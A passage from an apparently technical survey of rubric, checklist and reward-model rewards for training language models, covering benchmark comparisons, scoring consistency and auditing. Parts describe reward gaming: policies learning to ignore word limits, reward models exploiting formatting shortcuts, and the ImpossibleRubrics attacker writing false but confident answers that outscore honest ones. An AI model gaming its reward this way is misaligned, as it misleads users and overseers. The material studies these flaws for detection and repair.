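Model size confounds this comparison. The judge has 35 billion parameters, although it uses only about 3 billion at a time, and GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. Another run helps separate the judge's effect from the rubric's. When the overall score the same judge gave was the only reward, the trained policy got 64.6 on IFEval and 53.2 on WritingBench. Adding the rubric raised those scores by 0.1 and 4.7 points, respectively. The large lead over Skywork on IFEval therefore probably comes more from the judge than from the rubric, though the rubric did help with writing. It is still unknown how a reward model of the judge's size would have done.

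A smaller problem is that the scale of the reward affects the size of each update, because the team's update doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Skywork's result might have been different if its scores had been scaled differently.

The full reward also raised three other policies' average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points, but those runs did not compare it with another reward. Rubrics do not always help a policy follow instructions. Another team used a large bank of rubrics to train Rubicon-Preview from Qwen3-30B-A3B. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Rubicon-Preview scored 8.6 points higher than the original model on Arena-Hard, but its IFEval score was 82.7, down from 85.4. Weng and colleagues' own reward raised Qwen3-30B-A3B to 87.5 on IFEval, though with different training data and settings.

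### Why a worse ranker can train a better policy

Rubrics alone scored 77.0 at ranking answers, below both Skywork (84.1) and the judge's overall score (80.0). Yet they trained a better policy than Skywork did on average, and a policy that wrote better than the one trained on the overall score. Model size can't explain the difference between rubrics and the overall score, because both rewards came from the same judge.

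The ranking test's coverage is part of the explanation. RewardBench 2 averages six categories, and Skywork had big leads on factuality and safety, which none of the three training benchmarks is meant to measure. But coverage can't fully explain the result, because Skywork also ranked answers better in the category for precise instructions, by 66.2 to 54.4, yet the policy trained with it followed instructions worse.

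A ranking test can also contain answers that differ much more than rollouts do. In training, the reward has to separate 16 answers that one policy wrote to one prompt, and an overall rating may leave many of them tied. A rubric with ten criteria can still give those answers different scores, even if it makes more mistakes on an ordinary ranking test.

The kind of mistake a reward makes matters too, and average accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show it. For example, one hypothetical reward might rank 90% of pairs correctly, with all its mistakes on pairs where the more polished answer breaks a word limit, while another ranks only 80% correctly but makes its mistakes at random. The first wins the ranking test, but in training it favours the polished answer every time polish conflicts with the limit, so the policy learns to ignore word limits. The second favours the better answer 80% of the time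 and the worse one 20% of the time, so over many rollouts its net push is in the right direction and 60% as strong as that of a perfect reward.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a similar reversal and give some examples of the mistakes behind it. They collected 130,000 real user instructions and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each. They first gave the model answers of varying quality from four smaller models, then had it list the ways an answer could fail and assign each item a weight. To score an answer, they had the same model rate it on each item 25 times from 0 to 100 and averaged the ratings. Where code could check an item, the result of that check counted for half of the item's score.

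The optimiser was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers instead of scored groups. For each prompt, the team sampled two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and let the reward decide which was better. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest differences and trained on those. Only the source of the verdicts changed:

| Source of the verdicts | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
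|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Older Skywork reward model, 27B | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers meet stated requirements. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compare whole answers with those of another model, and their figures here are corrected for style or length. On RewardBench, an earlier ranking test, the Skywork model scored 89.9 on difficult chats and 98.1 on reasoning, compared with 80.7 and 88.5 for checklists. Yet checklists trained the better policy on all three tests of requirements, while Skywork trained the better one on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The reversal is therefore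 only partial, and the paper's title overstates its results.

Without checklists, training with the same 72-billion-parameter judge gave lower scores on every benchmark and did no better overall than training with much smaller reward models, so the judge's size doesn't explain the gains from checklists. Code doesn't fully explain them either, since checklists without code still reached 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the judge alone. Checklist quality mattered more on some benchmarks than others. When the model wrote the checklists from the instruction alone, the InFoBench score hardly changed, but IFEval fell to 69.5, below the starting policy.

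One prompt asked for a sentence containing the word "dense". The policy wrote two acceptable sentences about a forest. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. A gap as large as Skywork's could put the pair among the 40% used for training, where it would teach a wording preference unrelated to the request. The judge without a checklist missed a clear difference in quality, giving 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of fragments in several languages.

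On FollowBench, the Skywork-trained policy improved slightly on format and style constraints, but its score on content constraints fell from 60.0 to 52.8. Content constraints are qualifications within a question, such as a request to take inflation into account when discussing interest rates. Training with checklists instead raised the content score to 66.4. This pattern fits the invented example, in which a reward is usually right but regularly overlooks one kind of requirement.

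### What separate criteria for each prompt add

A rubric could beat a reward model even if the same rubric served every prompt. To test whether tailoring rubrics to each prompt helps, an experiment must compare them with a shared rubric, using the same judge and training data. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, prompt-specific rubrics beat a shared one, but later results are more mixed.

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO under four rewards:

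| What the judge reads | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| Shared rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| Rubric for each question | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

Training with separate rubrics beat training with the shared one by 0.90 points on average and by 9.22 on IFEval. Without IFEval, the shared rubric was ahead by about 0.5 points. On health and writing, separate rubrics did worse than even a judge with no criteria.

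The team's method for making rubrics may be partly to blame. In one medical example, an answer earns 10 points for identifying a particular virus and loses 10 for leaving out a distinction between two amino acids. These criteria reward facts from the source document. HealthBench also rewards more general habits, such as noticing missing context, and a rubric for accuracy, completeness and clarity may teach those better. The nine-point gap on IFEval is weaker evidence than it would be if scores varied less. The policy started as a base model with no training in following instructions, and its score ranged from 10.54 to 54.88 depending on the reward.

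A narrower shared rubric comes much closer to separate ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing, so a shared rubric only had to cover one kind of task. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge throughout. They also tested rubrics that a language model revised during training, using a stored record of earlier answers and earlier revisions. Averaging their results over seven benchmarks gives:

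| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 46.3 |
| Judge with no rubric | 51.8 |
| Judge with no rubric but with reference answers where available | 52.7 |
| Shared rubric, fixed | 53.1 |
| Rubric for each prompt, fixed | 53.4 |
| Shared rubric, revised during training | 54.8 |
| Rubric for each prompt, revised during training | 55.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training against a capable judge. Giving the judge a shared written rubric added 1.3 points, and giving it a separate fixed rubric for each prompt added another 0.3. The separate rubrics beat the shared one on all seven benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Repeated tests of a single trained policy varied by about as much, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 1.5. Revising the rubrics helped more than making them specific to each prompt, since a revised shared rubric beat fixed separate ones.

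On IFEval, the gap between fixed rubrics was 0.1 points, compared with 9.22 in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The two experiments used different starting policies and different shared rubrics. A shared rubric written for instruction-following tasks can include an instruction to check every constraint in the prompt, and a capable judge can then find the constraints itself. The judge has no reason to look for them if the rubric is about accuracy and clarity.

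With revised rubrics, the model trained on the shared rubric scored higher on WritingBench than the one trained on per-prompt rubrics, 60.4 to 59.8. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B as the policy, and the shared-rubric model again scored higher, 75.0 to 73.8. It scored lower on the other writing benchmark both times. Many qualities of good writing apply to most prompts, so a separate rubric for each prompt adds less.

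Drawing gives separate criteria more to do, because each request names different objects. Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RULER*, trained Qwen3-8B to write code for vector drawings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six criteria for each request, always covering the same three areas: whether the drawing shows what the user asked for, its form and composition, and its style. A model that can read images then scored the finished drawings. The team kept the policy and the optimiser fixed and changed the reward:

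| Reward | Illustrations | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Mixture of three automatic image scores | 0.464 | 0.262 |
| Shared rubric | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Rubric for each request | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The shared rubric produced 87% of the total gain on illustrations and 68% on icons. Separate criteria added the rest, even though the test was biased against them because GPT-5-mini graded the drawings with the shared rubric, which the other policy had trained on. Over five repeated evaluations, the icon score for separate criteria averaged 0.662, so their lead on icons may be closer to 0.07 than 0.09.

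Per-prompt criteria can also be worse than shared ones. When the team told the rubric writer to be stricter and focus on structure, the trained policy scored 0.536 on illustrations, compared with 0.660 using the shared rubric. The instructions to the rubric writer can matter more than whether each prompt gets its own criteria.

The clearest advantage for separate criteria comes from a task where a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a crafting game in which an agent has to make an item and can delegate subtasks to copies of itself. Before a copy starts, the agent writes weighted criteria for its subtask, and the same network later scores the copy's work against them. Agents completed 72.26% of the games with new criteria for each subtask, compared with 67.77% with one rubric for all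 subtasks.

These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.1, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. It was widest on hard games, at 73% to 62%, and absent on easy ones. Training with a simple pass or fail from a program for each subtask led to 68.93%, so a shared rubric was no better than no rubric. A criterion like "Did the copy complete its task?" is weak when one copy has to find wood and another has to build a tool from it.

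In these experiments, separate criteria help most when the conditions for success change from prompt to prompt and the shared rubric doesn't direct the judge to them. This is true of subtasks, icons and lists of explicit constraints, but mostly not of writing. Medical questions remain unsettled. Separate rubrics did better in Gunjal and colleagues' work, 4.5 points worse in Li and colleagues', and about the same in Wu and colleagues'. On the sertraline question, a strong judge with a shared rubric might look for withdrawal symptoms without being told to, so a separate rubric would add little.

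### When the test resembles the reward

Several of these benchmarks grade answers much as a rubric reward does. HealthBench and WritingBench use rubrics, and InFoBench counts how many requirements an answer meets. A policy trained to satisfy lists of criteria for a model judge has an advantage on such tests, even if readers would not prefer its answers. Judges that see no rubric sometimes prefer the untrained model.

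Tests that compare whole answers probably favor learned reward models, because these models learn from comparisons of the same kind. Viswanathan and colleagues found that checklists won every test of requirements and the Skywork model won both tests of overall preference, so a developer could make either reward look better by choosing the benchmarks.

Results that go against this tendency are therefore stronger evidence. Skywork beat rubrics alone on WritingBench, even though that benchmark grades with rubrics, and a judge with no criteria beat separate rubrics on HealthBench. The way each benchmark grades answers would not easily explain either result.

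A benchmark graded by code needs no judge, but it can still resemble the training reward. The executable checks of Weng and colleagues cover word counts, required phrases and numbers of paragraphs, and IFEval tests the same sort of constraint. Adding the checks raised the IFEval score by 3.5 points and the WritingBench score by 0.9. The team removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks, so the policy was trained on the skill IFEval tests but not on its questions. Even so, the larger gain is little evidence of how the policy would advise a patient.

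People can provide a more independent test by comparing the rival policies directly. Ran and colleagues had raters compare drawings for 150 requests without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, the policy trained with separate criteria won 90% of comparisons with its untrained starting model and 66% with Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size. But the raters didn't compare it with the policy trained on the shared rubric, so the evidence that separate criteria were better still comes from GPT-5-mini's scores.

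## Checking that like answers are scored alike

When Ran and colleagues re-evaluated the same policy, its icon scores shifted slightly. A shift that small may be harmless, but a reward that scores equally good answers differently pushes the policy towards differences that don't matter.

Consistency can fail in three ways. A judge may score the same answer differently on a second reading. A model that writes a new specification for the same prompt may choose different criteria. And two prompts that ask for nearly the same thing may end up with different standards. The four designs are exposed to these failures in different ways:

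| | Same answer, scored again | Same prompt, standard written again | Similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single reward model** | Exactly the same score | No written standard, though retraining can change scores | Same weights, but wording can change the score |
| **Shared rubric** | Judge may vary | A rewrite affects every prompt at once | Same criteria |
| **Generative reward model** | Criteria and verdicts may both vary | Happens at every scoring | Same weights, but new criteria each time |
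| **Per-prompt specification** | Judge may vary | Criteria may vary from draft to draft | Separate criteria |

### When only the wording changes

A single reward model is sure to repeat its score only if the input is identical. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the answer pairs of the RewardBench test in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations include ordinary ones, such as typos and paraphrases, and adversarial ones, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of correct code.

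Accuracy fell across the ten reward models tested. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always has its result in a box and the wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent ability at maths came from recognising the box. The three generative models among the ten had similar drops in accuracy.

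The team's remedy was to train a reward model to score an answer and its paraphrase alike:

loss = (score − label)² + *α*(score − score of the paraphrase)²

A larger *α* puts more weight on consistency. On difficult chats, the alterations lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points and the new model's by 8.7. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on the unaltered chats, 66.4% instead of 70.6%, but the new model was still more accurate on the altered ones, at 57.7% compared with 54.1%.

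Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, changed only the wording of the prompt. Each prompt asked for an answer in a certain style, such as a precise legal definition, and came in three wordings. They counted how often a scorer ranked the same four answers identically under all three:

| Scorer | Picked the better of two answers | Same ranking under all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.0% | 58.0% |
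| Qwen3-235B, scoring answers separately | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring answers separately | 52.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 10.1% |

The single reward model was the most consistent scorer here, but it still changed its ranking in 42% of cases. The judges had no rubric, so the result is weak evidence of how they would score with a specification. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two reward models that Zhou and Li derived from DPO-trained policies kept the same ranking in 56% and 59% of cases, but they picked the better answer only about 55% of the time.

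### Finding where the variation comes from

With written criteria, a developer can measure how much variation comes from the judge and how much from the specification. The writer produces several specifications for one prompt, and the judge scores one answer several times under each. The variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between the specifications' mean scores + average variance of repeated scores under one specification

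Suppose one answer to the sertraline question gets mean scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 under three specifications. The overall mean is 0.75, so the variance between specifications is (0.15² + 0² + 0.15²) ÷ 3 = 0.015. Suppose repeated scores under any one specification have a variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02). The total variance is then 0.0154, and about 97% of it comes from differences between specifications.

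Averaging ten scores under one specification would cut the judge's part to 0.00004 and leave the 0.015 untouched. A developer who tested only the judge would think the reward was good to within about 0.02, when another draft of the criteria could have moved it by 0.15. (Three drafts give only a rough estimate. Dividing by two instead of three, the usual correction for a small sample, gives 0.0225.)

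Judges seem to give consistent verdicts when they apply the same narrow criterion repeatedly. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check ten fixed maths solutions ten times each, and its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. If that is the chance that two verdicts on the same criterion match, one verdict has an average variance of (1 − 0.983) ÷ 2 = 0.0085. A score that averages ten criteria with independent errors would then have a variance of 0.00085 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

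Overall ratings without a rubric can be much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance came from repeating the ratings. Xie and colleagues used different tasks and judges, so the lack of a rubric may not fully explain the extra noise.

The model that writes the criteria also affects how repeatable the judge's verdicts are. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 checked software patches five times against each of 200 criteria, 100 written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by Qwen3-32B. Its verdicts varied on 2% of Claude's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. The researchers attribute this consistency to their instruction that each criterion should test one thing and make sense by itself.

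A judge can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct verdict. The judge that Xie and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on only 89.3% of 664 criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a harsher test that reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdicts should have reversed too, but the judge kept its original verdict on 83% of the answers written by Gemma and 68% of those written by LLaMA. Verdicts that depend so little on the criteria will look very repeatable.

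### Writing the specification again

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, trained a model that writes a rubric for each image request and then scores two images against it. They sampled five rubrics per request and measured how close the criteria were in meaning:

| Rubrics compared | Generating images | Editing images |
|---|---|---|
| For the same request | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| For different requests of the same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
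| For requests of different types | 0.563 | 0.612 |

The team concludes that the rubrics are largely stable. However, even rubrics for different types of request scored 0.56 to 0.61. If identical criteria would score 1, writing rubrics for the same request closes slightly less than half of the gap between that baseline and 1. The weights of matched criteria also differed by 0.10 to 0.11 between drafts, which is a lot when a rubric has only three or four weights that add up to 1.

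The table also gives some evidence on whether similar prompts get similar standards. Rubrics for two requests of the same type were only 0.03 to 0.04 closer to each other than rubrics for requests of different types. The types are broad, though, so two requests to add an object to a picture may need quite different checks.

Changing which model writes the rubrics also has a large effect. When the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write rubrics for the same 400 comparisons, the average overlap between two models' criteria was 0.534. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding from another study, GER-Eval, where generated rubrics were consistent within one model but not across models.

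Different criteria can still produce similar scores, so it is better to compare the scores themselves. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that use software tools. GPT-5.1 wrote five specifications for each of 200 tasks, and eight rollouts per task were scored under each specification. Two specifications' average scores for the same task differed by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Programs make every check except whether the agent refused, so nearly all of this variation comes from the specifications.

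The gap was 0.07 on harmful tasks, where a good specification mostly has to require a refusal and forbid tool use. It was about 0.17 on harmless and sensitive tasks, which leave the writer more choices. For comparison, GPT-5.1's scores differed by 0.115 from those under human-corrected specifications. Asking the same model for another draft therefore changed scores about as much as human correction did. Pass-or-fail verdicts can be even more fragile. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), redrawn rubrics gave mixed verdicts in 27 of 45 test environments.

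### Variation that cancels in training

Loye and colleagues averaged over eight rollouts before comparing specifications, so their figure mainly measures how strict each specification is overall. GRPO removes that strictness when it subtracts the group's mean, but it can't remove disagreement about which rollout is better.

Take the three specifications from the variance example and two invented answers, E and F:

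| | Specification 1 | Specification 2 | Specification 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of E** | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **Score of F if only strictness varies** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| E's lead | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| **Score of F if the criteria favour different things** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| E's lead | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

E's scores have a variance of 0.015 in both cases. If the three specifications differ only in strictness, the policy learns the same thing about E and F from each of them. If their criteria favour different things, perhaps withdrawal symptoms in one and kindness in another, the answer the policy learns to write depends on which specification is used. A developer should therefore split the variance of the gap between the answers' scores as well as the variance of the scores themselves.

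The same distinction applies to judges. When language models graded school essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), differences in the judges' overall severity made up 17% of the variance in grades, disagreements over particular essays about 14%, and repeated grading about 8%. Twelve judges' average grades for one set of essays spanned 219 points, yet their correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A judge's overall severity doesn't affect the correlation, nor does it affect GRPO when one judge scores the whole group.

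Severity no longer cancels if a developer sends a group's rollouts to different judges or scores them under different drafts of the specification. Suppose E and F are equally good, and the three drafts differ only in severity. Scoring each answer under its own randomly chosen draft gives the gap between their scores a variance of 2 × 0.0154 = 0.031, or a standard deviation of 0.18. Scoring both under the same draft leaves only the judge's noise, and the gap's standard deviation falls to 0.03.

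### Strict and lenient prompts

Specifications for different prompts will rarely be equally strict. Suppose one prompt has a lenient specification and another a strict one, and the policy writes four answers to each:

| | Scores | Minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| **Strict** | 0.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

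Dividing by the standard deviation gives the two prompts identical advantages. Without that division, the strict prompt's advantages are twice as large because its scores are more spread out, not because their average is low. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 would have given the same advantages as the lenient prompt's scores, even without the division.

Division fixes this imbalance but magnifies noise in groups whose scores are nearly equal. Kan and colleagues had this problem when they trained their scoring model. Late in the run, its average reward collapsed and its responses suddenly grew much longer. Training stayed stable when they left out groups whose rewards had a very small standard deviation. A developer who divides should probably do the same, although this discards some rollouts.

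Strictness matters again when someone uses the raw scores. A developer who keeps every answer scoring above 0.5 as training data would keep all four from the lenient prompt and none from the strict one. Someone comparing averages of 0.9 and 0.2 might also conclude that the policy is much worse at one subject, when only the specifications differ.

Users can also notice when similar prompts are scored differently. Suppose one patient asks "Can I stop sertraline?" and another asks "Is it safe to come off sertraline?" If only the first prompt's specification has a criterion about urgent warning signs, the policy may learn to mention them only for that wording. Subtracting each group's mean reward doesn't fix this, because the two specifications reward different content.

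### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to write one specification per prompt and keep it fixed. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why this steadies training. Its system, Rubric-ARM, takes turns training a rubric writer and a judge, and rewards each when the judge picks the answer that the preference data marks as better. While the judge trains, the system draws one rubric per example and reuses it.

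Let *p* be the chance that the judge is right with a given rubric. With the rubric frozen, the variance of the judge's update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) and comes only from the judge's own uncertainty. When the writer trains, the rubric changes from sample to sample, which adds another term:

variance of the writer's update = average of *p*(1 − *p*)*u*² + variance of *pu* across rubrics

Here *u* is the push that a reward for that rubric gives to the writer's weights. Suppose two rubrics are equally likely, with pushes of +1 and −1, and the judge is right 90% of the time with the first and 60% with the second. The judge's uncertainty adds 0.165 to the total variance, the average of 0.09 and 0.24. The average pushes are +0.9 and −0.6, so switching between rubrics adds a variance of 0.56, or 77% of the total. Xu and colleagues therefore train the judge on frozen rubrics before they train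 the writer.

However, the formula leaves out the group mean that GRPO subtracts. In this example the mean reward is 0.75, and subtracting it turns both average pushes into +0.15, which removes the switching term. Freezing the rubric therefore probably steadies real training less than the formula implies. Kan and colleagues give a simpler reason for keeping the rubric fixed during reinforcement learning, that scores based on different criteria and weights are not comparable.

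A frozen specification is consistent but may be wrong. If the writer happens to produce a draft that scores an answer at 0.60, that answer gets about 0.60 for the whole run. Writing a new draft at each step would partly average out such errors.

Averaging scores over several specifications makes them depend less on any one draft. With three independent drafts, the variance between specifications falls from 0.015 to 0.005, and the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.07. But scoring 16 answers on four criteria each would then take 192 verdicts instead of 64. As with DeepSeek-GRM's repeated judgments, averaging does not remove shared mistakes, so drafts from different models should help more than repeated drafts from one.

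Averaging judges' ratings is a separate measure. The method in *Judging the Judges* (2026) calculates each judge's expected rating from the probabilities it gives to the possible ratings, and gives more weight to judges whose probabilities are concentrated. It can also drop cases where the judges disagree. In the worked example, averaging would address only the 3% of the variance that comes from judging.

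The remaining option is to derive every specification from a common text. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a shared rubric that a model wrote five times, each time from a different sample of preference data. The standard deviation in benchmark accuracy across the five versions was only 0.3 to 0.4 points, although similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same verdict on each answer. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that converting a rubric into a locked scoring specification kept a judge's performance relatively stable when researchers reworded or reordered the rubric.

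Loye and colleagues have GPT-5.1 fill in templates for each task, but they use the same weights for the main headings in all tasks of one type. Across three policies, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with these shared weights than when a model chose weights for each task, and usefulness changed by between −1.0 and +0.8 points. Sharing the weights did little harm there, but sharing the criteria would do more, because they would be less detailed and any flaw in them would affect every prompt.

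The standards may still differ under a common text, because the writer has to interpret it for each prompt. To check, a developer can score the same answers under the specifications for both wordings of the sertraline question and see whether the rankings agree.

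## Auditing what the reward asks for

If the specifications for the two sertraline prompts rank the same answers differently, a developer can read both and look for the criterion responsible. A single reward model has no written specification, so an auditor has to work out what it rewards from its training data, its scores, or the numbers inside the network.

| | What an auditor can inspect | What stays hidden |
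|---|---|---|
| **Single reward model** | Preference data, scores on test pairs, the weights | Why annotators chose as they did, and what the network learned from their choices |
| **Shared rubric or constitution** | The whole text | How a model interprets the text for each prompt |
| **Generative reward model** | The criteria and critiques behind each score | Whether the text explains the score, and what the model will write next time |
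| **Per-prompt specification** | Criteria, weights, code and the record of verdicts | Criteria that nobody wrote, and how the judge understood the rest |

### Probing a single reward model

The simplest test compares the rewards for two answers that differ in one respect, such as the same advice with and without headings. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on five high-quality reward models and found that the familiar problems of length, flattery and overconfidence persisted, along with a bias toward the styles of particular language models. But an auditor has to suspect a bias before building pairs to test for it.

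Ready-made test pairs also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for them in RewardBench 2. In the safety pairs, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared, so a reward model could score well on them by recognising apologies. In the factuality pairs, the label was related to headers.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open reward models without first guessing what might be wrong with them. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Sorting the scores ranks every answer from highest to lowest.

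The rankings differed a lot between models, even those from the same developer. They also changed with the framing of the question, and common tokens tended to score too high. In one model, "love" and "wonder" were near the top, while a word for Black people scored about as low as "killers". Few auditors would have written a test pair to catch that low score, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training against harmful text.

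The search can be exhaustive only because the answers are so short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers the researchers used an optimiser that looks for high and low scores without trying every possibility. One-word answers are also very different from advice about sertraline, so the method can reveal an ugly association in the network, but it can't show whether the network would score answer A above answer B for being warmer.

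Other researchers examine the reward model's internal activity. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits this activity into features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. One responded to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. There were too many features for people to interpret, so GPT-4o described them from examples. An auditor who uses those descriptions is therefore relying on GPT-4o to have described the features accurately.

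### Recovering criteria from preferences

An auditor can also start from the preference data and try to recover the standard behind it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) reverses the method of Bai and colleagues by having a language model read labelled pairs and propose principles that would explain the choices.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a more statistical method on seven datasets. They turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to represent the difference with a few of 32 features. GPT-5 then named each feature from examples. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

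In votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, answers that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often. In Anthropic's comparisons, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. A developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory standards. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing general performance.

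The features accounted for 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, leaving about a third unexplained. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and code questions. The features correlate with annotators' choices, but this doesn't prove that annotators chose an answer because of them.

Recovered principles are hard to apply. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave language models lists of principles recovered from three datasets and asked them to predict new labels. The models were right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some labels are noisy, so no list could reach 100%, but the larger problem is that a list doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. The team also took a majority vote across the principles, which matched the language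 model's verdict in only 73% of cases.

Even single principles were ambiguous. Two different language models agreed on which answer a principle favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the same model applied twice. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%. Different lists of principles could also predict the labels equally well, so an auditor who finds a list that predicts them hasn't necessarily found the annotators' reasons.

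All of this describes the data, but a reward model can depart from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that two reward models trained by one developer on the same preferences ranked different words highest in the token search because they began as different language models. An auditor should therefore test any recovered criterion on the reward model itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this by generating explanations for a model's scores and filtering them with counterfactual answers. From 50 pairs, it found six suspected weaknesses, including rewarding padding and prestigious-sounding language.

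### A fault that a reader can find

An auditor can sometimes find the fault in a written specification by reading it. One task in *ImpossibleRubrics* supplies documents about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, and COVID-19. It requires a single definitive probability, to one decimal place, that the drug prevents certain outcomes, with no hedging and complete fidelity to the documents. But the documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so no honest answer can give the number.

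Claude Sonnet wrote this rubric, shown here in shortened form:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage to one decimal place | 15 |
| Uses no hedging | 15 |
| Prevention: gives 0.0%, because there are no trials | 20 |
| Hospital patients: gives 0.0% or a figure near 50%, tied to the uncertain evidence | 20 |
| Justifies the number with the definition of very low certainty | 15 |
| Keeps the number consistent and explains where it comes from | 10 |
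| Uses only the documents supplied | 5 |

An answer that put the probability at 0.0% scored 100. An honest answer, which explained that the documents support no estimate, scored 36.

The third criterion treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. Anyone who compares it with the documents could spot this, especially since a note to the grader describes 0.0% as "the only defensible packet-faithful answer". A single reward model might make the same mistake, but it would return only the two scores, without a written criterion that a reader could dispute.

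Correcting that criterion wouldn't be enough. If the auditor changes it to award its 20 points for stating that no estimate is possible, the false answer drops to 80 and the honest one rises to at most 56, so the false answer still scores higher. The first two criteria accurately repeat the user's demands, which are the problem on this task. An auditor who stops at the most obvious error will miss this, which is a good reason to rescore the answers after every repair.

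### How often rubrics reward a false answer

The benchmark has 169 impossible tasks of this kind, each with a certificate that lists what an honest answer must and must not claim. A rubric writer sees the question and documents but not the certificate. An attacking model then reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible. A judge scores this answer and an honest one, and a verifier checks the attacking model's answer against the certificate. The rubric fails if the attacking model's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

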